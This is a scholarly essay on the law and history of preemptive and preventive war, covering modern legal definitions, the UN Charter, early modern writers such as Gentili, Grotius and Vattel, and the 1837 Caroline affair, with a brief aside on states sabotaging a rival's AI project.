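# Preemption, prevention and the imminence criterion: when may a state strike first?

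## How does a preemptive attack differ from a preventive one?

In the law and theory of war, a preemptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes an enemy is about to attack it. A preventive attack is a first strike by a state that expects a rival to become more dangerous later, although the rival is not attacking or about to attack.

Suppose a government learns at midnight that its neighbour has fuelled and armed two hundred bombers near the border, and that the crews have orders to take off at dawn. If the government sends its own aircraft to destroy the bombers on the ground, its attack is preemptive. Now suppose it learns instead that the neighbour is building a factory that will start producing bombers in three years and will eventually give the neighbour the stronger air force. The neighbour has not ordered an attack and may never order one. If the government bombs the building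 site anyway, its attack is preventive.

### Timing, motive and evidence

The two cases differ in timing, in the attacker's motive and in the evidence, and writers disagree about which of these makes the difference.

Lawyers usually start with timing, asking whether the attack was imminent, meaning about to occur. The attack from the airfields is hours away, while any attack with the factory's bombers is at least three years away. Much of the dispute over first strikes concerns how soon an attack must be expected to count as imminent. Timing is an attractive test because outsiders can check it afterwards, at least roughly, but there is no obvious cutoff between a few hours and three years.

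Political scientists tend to focus on why a government attacks. Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, ties preemption to the advantage of moving first. Bombers are easier to destroy on the ground than in the air, so a government that is sure that war is imminent wants to strike first. He ties prevention to fear of decline. A government with this motive could live with today's balance of power but fights because it expects a worse one later. Levy writes that preemptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want war soon to avoid the risk of war on worse terms. A state with a preventive motive need not fire first. Levy's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders, on the historian Fritz Fischer's contested reading, wanted a war to block the rise of Russia but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

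The two kinds of attack also rest on different evidence. Fuelled bombers and written orders show what the neighbour has already done, while the case for striking the factory depends on a forecast of what some later government will do with aircraft that do not yet exist. The US Department of Defense drew the same contrast in its dictionary of military terms. An entry dating from 1961 defined a preemptive attack as one launched "on the basis of incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". Preventive war required only a belief that conflict, "while not imminent, is inevitable", and that delay would carry more risk. The department had dropped both entries by August 2011. A government that took "incontrovertible" literally could seldom have called an attack preemptive. *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, by the philosopher Ezekiel Vergara, goes further and bases the whole distinction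 on certainty that an unjustified violation of rights is coming, regardless of how soon.

In the two invented cases, timing, motive and evidence all support the same classification, but small changes can make them conflict. Suppose a spy brings out the neighbour's signed plan to attack on a fixed date three years from now, using the factory's first bombers. A strike on the factory would then be preventive by timing but arguably preemptive by Vergara's test. If instead the bombers are fuelled but nobody has seen any orders, and the neighbour holds an exercise in the same week every year, the feared attack is hours away but the evidence for it is poor. Motives can also be mixed. A government may face a real attack at dawn and still welcome the chance to destroy an air force whose growth has worried it for years. Its lawyers would cite the imminent attack, even though the cabinet minutes would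 show a preventive motive.

Levy is wary of treating "preventive war" as a type of war, partly because motives are mixed. The label would fit, he argues, if the preventive motive were enough on its own to cause the war, and he can think of no such case. He prefers to speak of a preventive motivation. His earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, treated that motivation as a link between a shift in power and the outbreak of fighting, alongside other causes.

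### The same words with different meanings

Different fields use the same terms to mean different things. In *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, Ashley Deeks (2015) warns that the legal terms "defy crisp definition", then distinguishes three kinds of self-defence by how soon and how certain the attack is. Anticipatory self-defence halts an attack that is imminent in the temporal sense, as when an enemy is about to launch missiles, and the defender must be virtually certain who will attack, when and where. Pre-emptive self-defence halts a tangible course of action that the defender has good reason to think will shortly turn into an attack. Preventive self-defence responds to a serious future threat when nobody can tell when or where an attack may come. Deeks adds that a strike may also count as preventive if no credible evidence shows that the target has the capacity and the intent to attack.

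By Deeks's definitions, the raid on the fuelled bombers is anticipatory, and a "pre-emptive" strike comes somewhat earlier, perhaps while the neighbour is still moving crews and bombs to the border. She notes that other lawyers use "anticipatory" for any self-defence that comes before the attack. Yoram Dinstein has added the term "interceptive" self-defence, and Matthew Waxman has added "precautionary" self-defence.

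Levy uses two terms where Deeks uses three, and he separates them mainly by motive. He defines prevention narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. He complains that broader definitions, including those used by theorists of anticipatory self-defence, cover too many different things and make it harder to say what caused a war. That is a sensible worry for someone explaining wars, but less pressing for a lawyer deciding whether one was legal. A strike on a small terrorist group that might attack some day is preventive under Deeks's definition but not necessarily under Levy's, because the group may never alter the balance of military power between states.

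In September 2002, as the United States debated war with Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked his general counsel, William Haynes, whether there was "some legal answer" to how preemption, preventive self-defence and anticipatory self-defence differ. Haynes (2002) replied in *Legal Distinction Between Preemption, Preventive Self-Defense, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that ordinary usage and the department's dictionary distinguished preemptive from preventive action by how imminent the threat was. But he wrote that international law "recognizes no difference", and that all three terms referred to the right to use force against an imminent threat before an armed attack. A panel of senior figures reporting to the Secretary-General of the United Nations (2004) did distinguish them, using "pre-emptively" for action against an imminent or proximate threat, "preventively" for action against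 one that is neither, and "anticipatory self-defence" for both.

The table applies these usages to the two invented cases and to one that falls between them.

| | Bombers fuelled, attack at dawn | Forces gathering, attack likely within weeks | Factory ready in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeks | Anticipatory | Pre-emptive | Preventive |
| United Nations panel | Pre-emptive | Pre-emptive, if weeks count as "proximate" | Preventive |
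| Levy | Preemption | Depends on the motive | Prevention, if the motive is fear of decline |
| Haynes | Any of the three terms | Any of the three, if the threat counts as imminent | None of them, unless "imminent" stretches that far |

From here on, preemption means striking first because a state believes an enemy is about to attack and wants the advantage of the first blow. Prevention means striking when no attack is under way or about to start, because the state expects a rival to be more dangerous later. "Anticipatory self-defence" refers only to force used before an armed attack that the state claims was imminent.

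### What the UN Charter forbids and allows

The modern law starts from the Charter of the United Nations, which came into force in 1945. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Bombing an airfield or a factory in another country is a use of force under any interpretation. Cases in which nothing explodes are harder to classify, such as when a state damages machinery through a computer network.

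The Charter leaves two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 51 also preserves each member's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with other states, "if an armed attack occurs". This right lasts until the Council has done what is needed to keep the peace, and a state that uses it must immediately report its actions to the Council.

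An armed attack is graver than a mere use of force. A patrol that fires a few shots across a border may break Article 2(4), but on the usual view the state it fires on has not suffered an armed attack and has no right to respond with a military campaign. For first strikes, though, the difficulty lies in the word "occurs", because in neither invented case has the neighbour attacked anyone. Lawyers who read Article 51 strictly conclude that both raids are illegal. Those who rely on the word "inherent" hold that the drafters preserved an older right to meet an imminent attack, which they trace to the *Caroline* affair, a dispute between Britain and the United States over a British raid in 1837. Deeks reports that two positions now appear to be minority views: that a state must wait until it has suffered an attack, and that preventive self-defence is lawful. In 1986 the International Court of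 Justice, the UN's principal court, declined to rule on whether a state may respond to an imminent attack.

Any claim of self-defence must also meet the conditions of necessity and proportionality. Both come from customary law, the rules that grow out of the accepted practice of states.

Necessity means that no peaceful or lesser means would stop the threat. The airfield raid probably meets this condition. No court or sanction can keep the bombers on the ground between midnight and dawn, though it might be worth telephoning the adversary to say that its plan has been discovered. The factory raid is much harder to defend, since three years leave room for negotiation, sanctions, new allies or a larger air force. Imminence is therefore a good part of the evidence for necessity. Waxman, whom Deeks quotes, adds that waiting until a specific attack is about to occur reduces mistakes, because by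 then the adversary is more likely to have exposed its true intentions. A state need not try every alternative and fail. In guidelines meant for the Security Council, the United Nations panel asked whether decision-makers had explored every non-military option and had reasonable grounds for believing that none would succeed.

Proportionality limits the defender to the force needed to stop the threat, and the panel's guideline is the minimum necessary scale, duration and intensity. Destroying the bombers and cratering the runways would meet that guideline, but going on to flatten the neighbour's capital would not. Proportionality is harder to judge for a strike on the factory, because the attack it is meant to prevent is only a forecast and nobody can say with confidence how large it would be. A government that forecasts a terrible enough war can make almost any strike look modest by comparison.

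### Why governments prefer one label

A government that strikes first has good reason to call the strike preemptive. The United Nations panel accepted that a threatened state may act alone if the attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. It rejected unilateral prevention because of the precedent: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." The panel argued that a state with good arguments and good evidence for a preventive strike should take them to the Security Council, and that if the Council refuses, there is by definition still time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment. The panel's report is not itself law, and its advice is of little use to a government that expects a veto in the Council. The panel also conceded that the Council's decisions had often been inconsistent and unpersuasive. Still, its position is close to the one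 that Deeks describes as common among states and scholars, and under it the bombing of the factory has far weaker legal standing than the bombing of the airfields.

The 2002 US National Security Strategy, as quoted in The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005), blurs the distinction between the terms. Within two sentences, the George W. Bush administration made the case for "anticipatory action", spoke of the need to "forestall or prevent" hostile acts and undertook to "act preemptively". It claimed this right even where "uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack", which is close to Deeks's definition of prevention. Haynes's reply to Rumsfeld also blurred the distinction. If the three terms mean the same thing in law, a state can defend a preventive strike as preemptive, provided it can describe the threat as imminent. Haynes had already suggested in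 August 2002 that a threat "need not be as demonstrably imminent" when the risk and the possible harm are greater.

According to the foreword of a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, officials and analysts have confused uncontroversial preemption with controversial prevention. Preemption is also controversial, since some lawyers read Article 51 strictly, but its better reputation explains why the word is attractive. The label has mattered more in speeches and strategy papers than in formal legal argument. Deeks finds that states have seldom based their legal case on striking before an attack, and that the United States defended the 2003 invasion of Iraq by citing Security Council resolutions.

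### A rival's AI project

Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem in a new form. Suppose a state comes to believe that a rival is two years from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that whoever builds it first will gain a lasting military advantage. The rival has attacked no one, and it may want the system mainly for science or profit. The state could bomb the data centre or secretly corrupt the system during training. According to the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), put forward in 2025, states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening such sabotage. The case resembles the bomber factory because the danger is still growing, the state acts out of fear and its argument for striking rests on forecasts. But there may never be a moment, like the fuelling of the bombers, when outsiders can see an attack coming and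 still have time to stop it. The sabotage also need not look like war, and Levy lists covert action as an alternative to preventive war rather than a form of it. May the state act against such a project, and would the act be preemptive, preventive or something else?

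## Did early modern writers allow war against a growing power?

Between 1598 and 1758, European lawyers and philosophers argued over whether a ruler could make war on a neighbour for becoming too strong. Most of the wars they discussed were preventive, since the neighbour was not about to attack. Alberico Gentili and Francis Bacon allowed such wars, Hugo Grotius condemned them, and Emer de Vattel allowed them only if the rising power had shown signs that it intended harm.

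### Fear as a ground for war

Gentili was arguing against the Spanish theologians. Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican who led the school of Salamanca in the sixteenth century, held that only harm already inflicted gave just cause for war. He saw war as a substitute for a court where none existed, so one side had to have done wrong, and a strong neighbour that had harmed nobody had not. Vitoria also rejected the enlargement of empire as a just cause, because both sides could then claim a just war and neither could lawfully fight the other. The same objection applies to fear, since two neighbours can be equally afraid of each other.

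Gentili, a Protestant, left Italy to escape the Inquisition. Classics of Strategy recounts that he became Regius Professor of Civil Law at Oxford in 1587. He published *De Jure Belli* (On the Law of War) in 1598, while England was at war with Spain, and he took England's side. He compared war to a duel between equals. Each side needed only a plausible claim to fight justly, so two states that feared each other could both do so without contradiction.

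In his chapter on defence for reasons of expediency, Gentili argues that a ruler may go to war because he fears an attack. He reasons that waiting is dangerous, and that it is easier to stop a prince from becoming too powerful than to deal with him afterwards. He adds that people kill a snake on sight, even if it has not bitten them. Gentili concludes that a just defence may anticipate dangers that are only probable or possible, as well as those an enemy has already planned and prepared.

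Gentili sees the problem with "possible" and partly retracts it. He does not allow war on every prince who becomes powerful, since a prince may gain territory innocently, by inheritance or election. A ruler needs a further reason to attack, which for Gentili is the other prince's ambition. His examples are the Ottoman Turks and the Spanish, whom he accuses of seeking universal dominion. They have not attacked everyone, but in his view whoever injures one state threatens all the others. England could therefore fight Spain over what Spain had done to another state. *Alberico Gentili's De iure belli*, a study of his sources, calls the book an incongruous attempt to reconcile natural law with reason of state, the doctrine that a ruler may do what the interests of the state require. Gentili's chapter supports that description, because he states a very broad permission and then narrows it with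 a condition that his own country's enemy plainly meets.

Bacon, a former Lord Chancellor of England, made a similar case in 1624 when he urged Prince Charles to support a war with Spain. He argued that a "just fear" justified war even without an invasion or injury, and that such a war was truly defensive. He adapted the test from Roman law, which gave relief to people who had acted under a fear that would move even a steady man, and asked what would frighten a steady senate. He ruled out slight suspicions and distant fears, and required a clear foresight of imminent danger.

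Bacon's evidence against Spain was largely its long record of acquiring territory. He wrote that nations facing a power bent on universal monarchy need not accept the courtesy of the Cyclops Polyphemus, who promised to eat Odysseus last. In his essay *Of Empire*, he advised princes to make sure no neighbour became better able to harm them, whether by gaining land or attracting trade. A neighbour's commercial success would then be a reason for alarm, though Bacon does not claim it would justify war by itself.

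### Why Grotius rejected fear

Grotius, a Dutch jurist, published *On the Law of War and Peace* in 1625. Bacon's tract on Spain was still unprinted, so Grotius was arguing against the older position that Gentili had defended. In the chapter *Defense of Person and Property*, he starts with private individuals. A person may kill an attacker only if the danger is immediate, but he need not wait for the blow. He may act once the attacker picks up a weapon, clearly intending to kill. But someone who discovers that an enemy plans to poison him, or to ruin him with bribed witnesses, may not kill the plotter, because knowing about the plot allows him to guard against it or go to court.

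Grotius accepts that the argument changes for states because they have no court to go to. He also holds that sovereigns may punish wrongs as well as ward them off. From this he infers that they may act against a remote aggression as well as an immediate one, though only indirectly. The abridged English translation obscures this with the phrases "armed prevention" and "indirect hostility". In the full text, acting indirectly means punishing a wrong that the other side has begun but not completed. Such a wrong could be a conspiracy already under way, but not a neighbour's growing treasury.

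Grotius disagrees with writers who allow war on a neighbour because its "increasing greatness" causes alarm. He grants that such a war may be expedient but denies that it can be just. In his view, the "bare probability" of future annoyance gives nobody a right to attack. He argues that human life offers no complete security and that the proper protection against uncertain fears is divine providence and defensive precaution. He draws on ancient authors who thought that fear leads people to commit crimes. One was Cato, who defended the people of Rhodes by asking whether Rome should do first what it accused them of intending to do.

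This only partly answers Gentili's point about waiting. A state that relies on precaution may one day find its walls too weak. Unlike Gentili, Grotius seems willing to accept that risk to avoid killing people who have done nothing.

Lubell (2014), in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*, traces the modern requirement of imminence to Grotius's sentence that "the danger must be immediate", which Grotius wrote about private self-defence. When he returns to states later in the work, in a passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*, he requires "moral certainty" that the neighbour has both sufficient forces and a full intention to do injury, but sets no time limit. Moral certainty is less than mathematical proof but enough for a prudent person to act on without serious doubt.

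Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, concludes that Grotius permitted preventive war in rare cases. The later passage does allow that reading, though it fits badly with Grotius's refusal to let states forestall remote aggression directly. In practice, the exception would rarely apply, because a ruler could hardly be morally certain of what a neighbour will intend in ten years, which the neighbour may not yet know either.

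Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist writing in 1672, took a position close to Grotius's. He held that fear justified war only when it was morally certain that the other side intended harm. Suspicion short of that certainty allowed a state to strengthen its own defences, but not to force its neighbour to provide guarantees.

The German philosopher Christian Wolff (1749) also denied that growing power was a just cause of war, or that preserving a balance among states was one by itself. But if a nation was clearly planning to subjugate others, he allowed them to form alliances against it, and any actual wrong it committed, however slight, then gave them a right to break its power by force.

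### Vattel's rule

In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss writer Vattel sets out both sides of the problem. He argues that a state that grows rich through good government is only doing its duty, and that a sovereign who inherits a province or gains one by free election wrongs nobody. But he also says that great powers seldom fail to oppress their neighbours when they can do so with impunity, and he asks whether the neighbours must wait until they have lost the means of defending themselves.

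Vattel starts from the principle that the only just cause of war is an injury already done or threatened. Power alone does not threaten an injury, because a threat also requires the will to carry it out. He therefore denies that an increase in power, "alone and of itself", gives a right to attack, even when a ruler claims that the safety of the people requires it.

But neighbours cannot see into a ruler's mind, so Vattel lets them rely on outward signs. A state that has given proofs of "injustice, rapacity, pride, ambition" is an object of suspicion. When it is about to gain a formidable addition to its power, the others may demand securities, such as hostages, fortresses or a promise backed by other states. If the state hesitates, they may use force. Pufendorf had held that mere suspicion could not justify such a demand. Vattel treats the demand as a test of the state's intentions and a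 refusal as further evidence of them.

Vattel says that the right to prevent a danger is "in a compound ratio" of its probability and the greatness of the evil. In the geometry of his time, compounding two ratios meant multiplying them, so the strength of the right varies with the probability of the attack multiplied by the harm it would do. If a state may act once this product reaches a certain level, doubling the harm halves the probability it must show. An 80 per cent chance of one loss would then give the same right as a 4 per cent chance of a loss twenty times as great.

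Vattel supplies no units and no value for *T*, and he probably meant the ratio as an illustration, but his advice follows it at the extremes. A state should wait until it is certain of the threat if the possible loss is slight, but if its survival is at stake, its "precaution and foresight cannot be extended too far". A ruler who sees defeat as the end of everything could conclude that almost any probability justifies war. The requirement of hostile will should prevent this, but Vattel weakens it by accepting "the first appearances" as a sufficient indication.

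Vattel defends acting on probability with an example. If a stranger in a forest levels a musket at a traveller, the traveller cannot be certain that the stranger means to kill him, but nobody would ask him to wait for the shot. The example shows that self-defence cannot always wait for certainty, but it supports preemption better than the preventive war Vattel uses it to defend. The traveller can see the gun pointing at him and has seconds to act, whereas a state watching a neighbour prepare to inherit a kingdom has time to negotiate, find allies and look for better evidence.

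His chapter sets out several rules for different situations. Four of the six below start with a step milder than war, but two of those four allow war if the neighbour will not give securities.

| What the neighbour has done | What Vattel allows |
|---|---|
| Grown strong justly, with no sign of bad intentions | Alliances with other states, and trade favours that exclude the neighbour |
| Built fortresses and gathered troops in peacetime, with an honest record and no current dispute | A request for an explanation, and ordinary precautions |
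| Made the same preparations, but given just reason to doubt its sincerity | A demand for securities, and war if it refuses |
| Shown ambition or injustice, and come close to a formidable gain in power | A demand for securities, and war if it hesitates |
| Become formidable, shown ambition, and done even a small injustice to another state | War alongside the injured state, to reduce the neighbour's power |
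| Revealed certain designs of conquest through its preparations | War before it attacks |

The argument in the fifth row follows Wolff and applies most widely. Vattel reassures politicians that acting justly will not leave them helpless, because states hardly ever gain great power without giving others just cause for complaint. If that is true, the ban on attacking a state merely for growing will seldom protect anyone. A government that wants to fight a rising power need only wait for its next offence, even a minor one against a third country. Gentili had reached a similar result by claiming that whoever injures one threatens all.

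Modern readers have drawn opposite lessons from Vattel. Lubell cites him for the rule that a state may not act on vague suspicions, while Dipert counts him a stronger supporter of preventive war than Grotius. The text supports both readings, because Vattel demands evidence of hostile will but accepts weak evidence when the stakes are high. Writers on evidence thresholds still disagree about whether high stakes justify acting on weak evidence.

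### The Spanish Succession

Vattel worked out his rule using the Spanish succession dispute of the previous generation. Charles II, who ruled Spain and its American colonies, the southern Netherlands, and much of Italy, died childless in November 1700. His will left all of these lands to Philip, Duke of Anjou, whose grandfather, Louis XIV of France, was already the strongest ruler in Europe. *The Spanish Succession*, a tract of 1840, records that the Cortes, the Spanish assembly, paid Philip homage when he took the throne in 1701. England, the Dutch Republic and the Austrian Habsburgs, who had their own claimant, formed an alliance to oppose the settlement, and the general war that followed lasted until 1713.

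Vattel first considers what the other powers could have done if Charles had left Spain to Louis himself. Louis would have acquired it by inheritance, and two nations are normally free to unite. But France and Spain could each defend itself alone, so Vattel thinks it reasonable to presume that they would be uniting to dominate their neighbours. Louis had also repeatedly shown his ambition, and the union threatened to subject Europe. Because the threatened harm was great and the evidence strong, the other powers could justly have fought to stop the union before Louis had used his new strength against anybody.

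In the real case, the crown went to a younger prince, Philip, who would rule Spain separately. The harm was smaller, since France would gain a friendly government in Madrid instead of an empire. Vattel reports that the sovereigns of Europe were so used to dreading Louis that they would not accept any French prince in Spain, even one the nation had invited. Philip kept the throne anyway, and Vattel concludes that "it has since appeared that their policy was too suspicious". The philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, finds this closing remark worrying, understandably, since the war had killed people across Europe for more than a decade.

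Vattel's verdict may be wrong, and his own rule may not support it. Early in 1701, Louis preserved Philip's claim to the French throne and moved French troops into fortresses in the Spanish Netherlands. In September he recognised the exiled Stuart claimant as king of England, after promising in an earlier treaty to accept William III. Vattel mentions none of this in his chapter, though these acts were newer and more specific signs of intent than Louis's general reputation. Given these signs, the allies had a fair case under Vattel's own test, and they had spent months negotiating before England and the Dutch declared war.

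Philip's later conduct does not prove that the allies were wrong to fear him, either. Under the peace settlement he had to renounce the French crown and give up the southern Netherlands and his Italian lands, so the Spain that the allies later found tolerable was weaker than the one they had gone to war over. France and Spain fought each other in 1719, which suggests that the family tie was weaker than people had feared, but they made alliances in 1733 and 1743. A preventive war changes the conditions that would have tested the forecast, so after thirteen years of fighting nobody could say what Philip would have done with the whole inheritance.

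### The balance of power

These arguments gained much of their appeal from the way European states grew. A marriage or a death could double a ruler's territory without anyone breaking a law, and the Habsburg emperor Charles V had acquired his dominions largely by inheritance. Vitoria's rule that only an injury justified war could seem irrelevant when the danger came from a lawful inheritance.

The alternative was to consider how power was distributed. Gentili praised Lorenzo de' Medici for keeping the princes of fifteenth-century Italy in balance, and applied the same idea to Spain and the Turks. By 1635, when a French herald declared war on Spain at Brussels, governments were using such arguments in public. Lesaffer's *Defensive Warfare, Prevention and Hegemony* examines the two crowns' justifications for that war, which included prevention and the fear of hegemony as well as ordinary defence.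 In 1713, the Treaty of Utrecht between Britain and Spain named a just balance of power as an aim of the peace.

Vattel describes Europe as "a kind of republic" whose members are independent but have a common interest in order and liberty. The balance of power is an arrangement in which no single state can dominate the others and dictate laws to them. A preventive war could therefore seem to serve the common interest. The states that fought Louis XIV could claim to be defending the independence of countries too weak to fight him, and an alliance was some evidence that the fear was more than one ruler's excuse for war.

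Even so, Vattel did not treat the balance of power as a general licence for war. He rejected a scheme, attributed to Henry IV of France, to make the great powers equal by force. He thought that creating this equality would require injustice, and that commerce and inheritance would soon upset it. He preferred alliances of weaker states, which let the strong state keep what it has but make it dangerous for that state to take more.

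The main objection to prevention is that every state's growth alarms someone. If England may attack Spain because Spanish power is rising, Spain may attack England when English trade and shipping expand. A state that arms itself out of fear also gives its neighbours a reason to be afraid. Grotius avoids this problem by rejecting growth as a ground for war, and Gentili can accept it because he thinks a war may be just on both sides. Vattel holds that only one side can be in the right, so he needs the signs of ambition to distinguish the dangerous state from the others that are growing.

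Vattel's view of England suggests how badly an observer can misjudge a state's ambitions. He praised England for holding the balance of Europe with its wealth and "formidable fleets", and thought that nobody feared for their liberty because the nation seemed "cured of the rage for conquest". In the year his book appeared, British forces took the fortress of Louisbourg from France, and within five years Britain had acquired Canada. A French reader could fairly have asked why Vattel saw a warning to Europe in Bourbon ambition but not in Britain's.

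### The ruler as judge in his own case

Vattel's rule excludes some wars. A ruler cannot attack a peaceful neighbour with an honest record simply because its revenues have doubled, or go to war over a small danger that he only suspects. If he has doubts, he must usually ask for an explanation or guarantees first, which gives the other side a chance to avoid war. Gentili's warning about snakes includes no such restrictions.

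These conditions are weakest, however, when a frightened or ambitious ruler most needs restraining. He estimates the probability and the harm himself, and exaggerating the harm lowers the proof he needs. Most great powers have committed some past injustice he can cite as a sign of their character. He also decides which securities to demand, so he can ask for something no government could accept, such as the surrender of the fortresses that protect it from him, and then treat the refusal as evidence against it.

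In the summer of 1756, Frederick the Great of Prussia asked Austria whether its military preparations were aimed at him, and then for a promise that it would not attack that year or the next. After Austria gave evasive replies, Frederick invaded Saxony, which lay between them. As Classics of Strategy notes, this began the Seven Years' War. He took papers from the Saxon archives and published extracts to show that his enemies had been plotting against him.

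Frederick had done much of what Vattel would require. He had seen the preparations, demanded an explanation and received no assurance, and historians agree that Austria and Russia were planning to attack him. A war against Austria might have satisfied Vattel's rule, but the case against Saxony was weaker. Saxony was hostile to Prussia, but it had a small army and had not committed itself to the planned attack. Frederick wanted its territory for his campaign and its money and men for his army. The evidence against Austria helped him justify invading Saxony, and no one had the authority to make him justify each war separately before he marched.

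In Vattel's wider theory, outsiders have only a limited part in correcting such decisions. He holds that nations are equal and none may judge another, so in doubtful cases the arms of both sides count as equally lawful in their outward effects. A ruler who starts an unjust war is still guilty, unless he made an honest and unavoidable mistake. Other states may form their own opinion and help the side they believe is right.

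*Regular War and Resort to Force in the Enlightenment*, a chapter on Wolff and Vattel, connects their view of just cause with the practice of publishing war manifestoes, in which sovereigns used the language of the law of nations to give plausible reasons for fighting. A ruler who expects neighbours to read his reasons has some motive to keep them respectable, and poor ones may lose him allies. But rulers usually publish a manifesto when the army is already moving, and a neighbour with its own quarrel against the victim may find even poor reasons convincing.

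## What did the Caroline exchange require, and what did the UN Charter keep of it?

Vattel let a ruler who feared attack judge for himself whether force was justified. In 1841 the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, set a stricter test. He told Britain that it could justify its raid on an American ship, the *Caroline*, only by showing that it had urgently needed to defend itself, that nothing milder would have worked and that it had used no more force than it needed. Article 51 of the UN Charter states none of these conditions, but courts and governments apply two of them, necessity and proportionality, to every claim of self-defence. Lawyers usually take Webster to have allowed a state to act before it is attacked. Courts and governments still disagree about whether the Charter allows this.

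### The raid and the letters

Late in 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada occupied Navy Island in the Niagara River. The island was British territory, but most of the men on it were Americans, and they fired on the Canadian shore and on boats in the river. The *Caroline*, a privately owned 45-ton American steamer, brought them men and weapons from New York. The British appear to have asked New York's governor to stop the traffic, without success. Their commander, Colonel McNab, decided that destroying the steamer would cut off the rebels' reinforcements and stop them from reaching the Canadian mainland.

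On 29 December the *Caroline* called at the island and then tied up at Schlosser, on the American side. That night Canadian militia crossed the river, boarded the steamer, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. An American named Amos Durfee died. Exaggerated accounts soon spread, but he was probably the only person killed, according to Waxman (2018) in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, a review of Craig Forcese's history of the affair.

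Britain's minister in Washington, Henry Fox, defended the raid as "self-defense and self-preservation". Andrew Stevenson, the American minister in London, wrote to the Foreign Secretary, Lord Palmerston, that the necessity had to be "imminent and extreme" and that the British had faced no imminent danger. Palmerston took more than three years to reply.

The quarrel revived in November 1840, when New York arrested a British subject, Alexander McLeod, and charged him with murder over the raid. Britain answered that the raid was an official act, so New York could not punish an individual for it. The federal government agreed but had no authority to order his release. In the autumn of 1841 General Winfield Scott put the risk of war at 50 per cent, though Forcese thinks this may be much too high. A jury then acquitted McLeod.

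Webster set out his demand during this crisis, in a letter to Fox of 24 April 1841. The following year Britain sent Lord Ashburton to Washington as a special envoy, and Webster repeated the passage to him on 27 July. Ashburton replied the next day that they were "perfectly agreed as to the general principles of international law", but insisted that the facts met Webster's test as fully as those of any similar case in history. Webster was not convinced. They left the disagreement unresolved and soon afterwards signed a treaty that settled most of the border disputes.

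### What Webster asked Britain to show

Webster put the burden of proof on the state that had used force. Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive".

"Necessity of self-defence" excludes raids meant to punish an enemy or gain an advantage. The militia's aim of cutting off weapons from men who were shelling Canada was defensive. But the militia had entered "the territory of a power at peace", which Webster would accept only in a case of "clear and absolute necessity".

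"Instant" concerns time, and Webster was thinking in hours, since he asked Britain to prove that its men could not have waited for daylight. But the word modifies the need to act, not the enemy's attack, and "imminent" does not appear in the passage.

"Overwhelming" could mean that the danger must threaten the state's survival. In *Docking the Caroline*, James Green compares the formula with what states have said and done since 1945 and concludes that a reasonable need for force is enough. In 1982 governments generally accepted that Britain could fight to recover the Falkland Islands from Argentina, although losing them would hardly have threatened Britain's survival.

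To show that it had "no choice of means", Britain had to establish that warning the people on board would have been impracticable or useless, and that seizing the ship would not have been enough. Webster therefore did not expect a state to try remedies that had no prospect of working, and Green reads the phrase as "no *reasonable* choice of means". The British case looks weak on this point because the *Caroline* had called at Navy Island that same day. The militia could have waited to attack it there, in British waters, though they would have been nearer the rebels' guns.

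Nobody could literally satisfy the requirement of "no moment for deliberation". The militia needed boats, a plan and an order, and an air force that learned at midnight of an attack due at dawn would also need a plan and an order. Deeks cites Michael Doyle's observation that virtually no use of force in history has met all of Webster's conditions. States have plainly relaxed the deliberation requirement where an attack has already happened. Britain took twenty-three days to respond to the invasion of the Falklands, and the coalition that freed Kuwait waited five months, though in both cases the invader was still occupying the territory. Green suggests calling this requirement "immediacy", meaning how soon the response must follow the attack, and keeping "imminence" for how soon an expected attack must come.

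The ban on excess is the source of the modern rule of proportionality. Webster complained that the militia had attacked in darkness, killed or wounded unarmed men as they slept, made no attempt to separate the innocent from the guilty, and sent the ship over the falls without caring who might still be aboard. He did not say exactly whether to measure excess against the scale of the attack or against the force needed to stop it, but he wrote that the necessity must limit the act, which favours the second approach. Green finds that governments mostly take the second approach too, although they also object when a response dwarfs the attack. States that share this approach can still disagree about its result. In 2006 Russia and Israel both judged Israel's campaign in Lebanon by what its purpose required, but they disagreed about whether it was proportionate.

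### An awkward precedent for striking first

The rebels had invaded British territory and opened fire weeks before the raid, though lawyers usually cite Webster's formula as the rule for anticipatory self-defence. In *The Merits of the Case*, Forcese quotes the English jurist Robert Phillimore, who defended the raid in 1842 on the ground that the rebels had "fired day and night upon the British frontier". In his history of the affair, Forcese concludes that the British were trying to weaken a "weeks-old attack" rather than forestall one that had yet to begin. Waxman admits that he too had mistakenly treated the raid as anticipatory. Green, who wrote in 2006 that the rebels had not yet attacked, has also revised his view.

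The raid was partly anticipatory, since the *Caroline* would have gone on carrying men and guns to the island. But as Deeks points out, so is all self-defence, because a state that has been attacked uses force to prevent the next attack. Unlike the British in 1837, who knew the rebels were hostile, a state that strikes first has to guess its enemy's intentions, and Webster did not specify in his letters how much evidence of them it should have.

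The men on Navy Island were also not acting for a state. The United States had not sent them and was officially neutral, though a British official complained that its authorities were "either unable or unwilling" to restrain them. Webster was objecting on behalf of a neutral country to a raid aimed at somebody else, which may explain why he made the test so strict. One scholar, Kearley, would confine the formula to peacetime raids of this kind, on the territory of a state that cannot or will not stop others from using it as a base. Green thinks this inference is tenuous, because nobody can know how widely Webster meant his words to apply. Webster's words don't directly cover a government that wants to bomb the airfields of a state preparing to attack it, and a state preparing an attack has a weaker claim to protection than a neutral.

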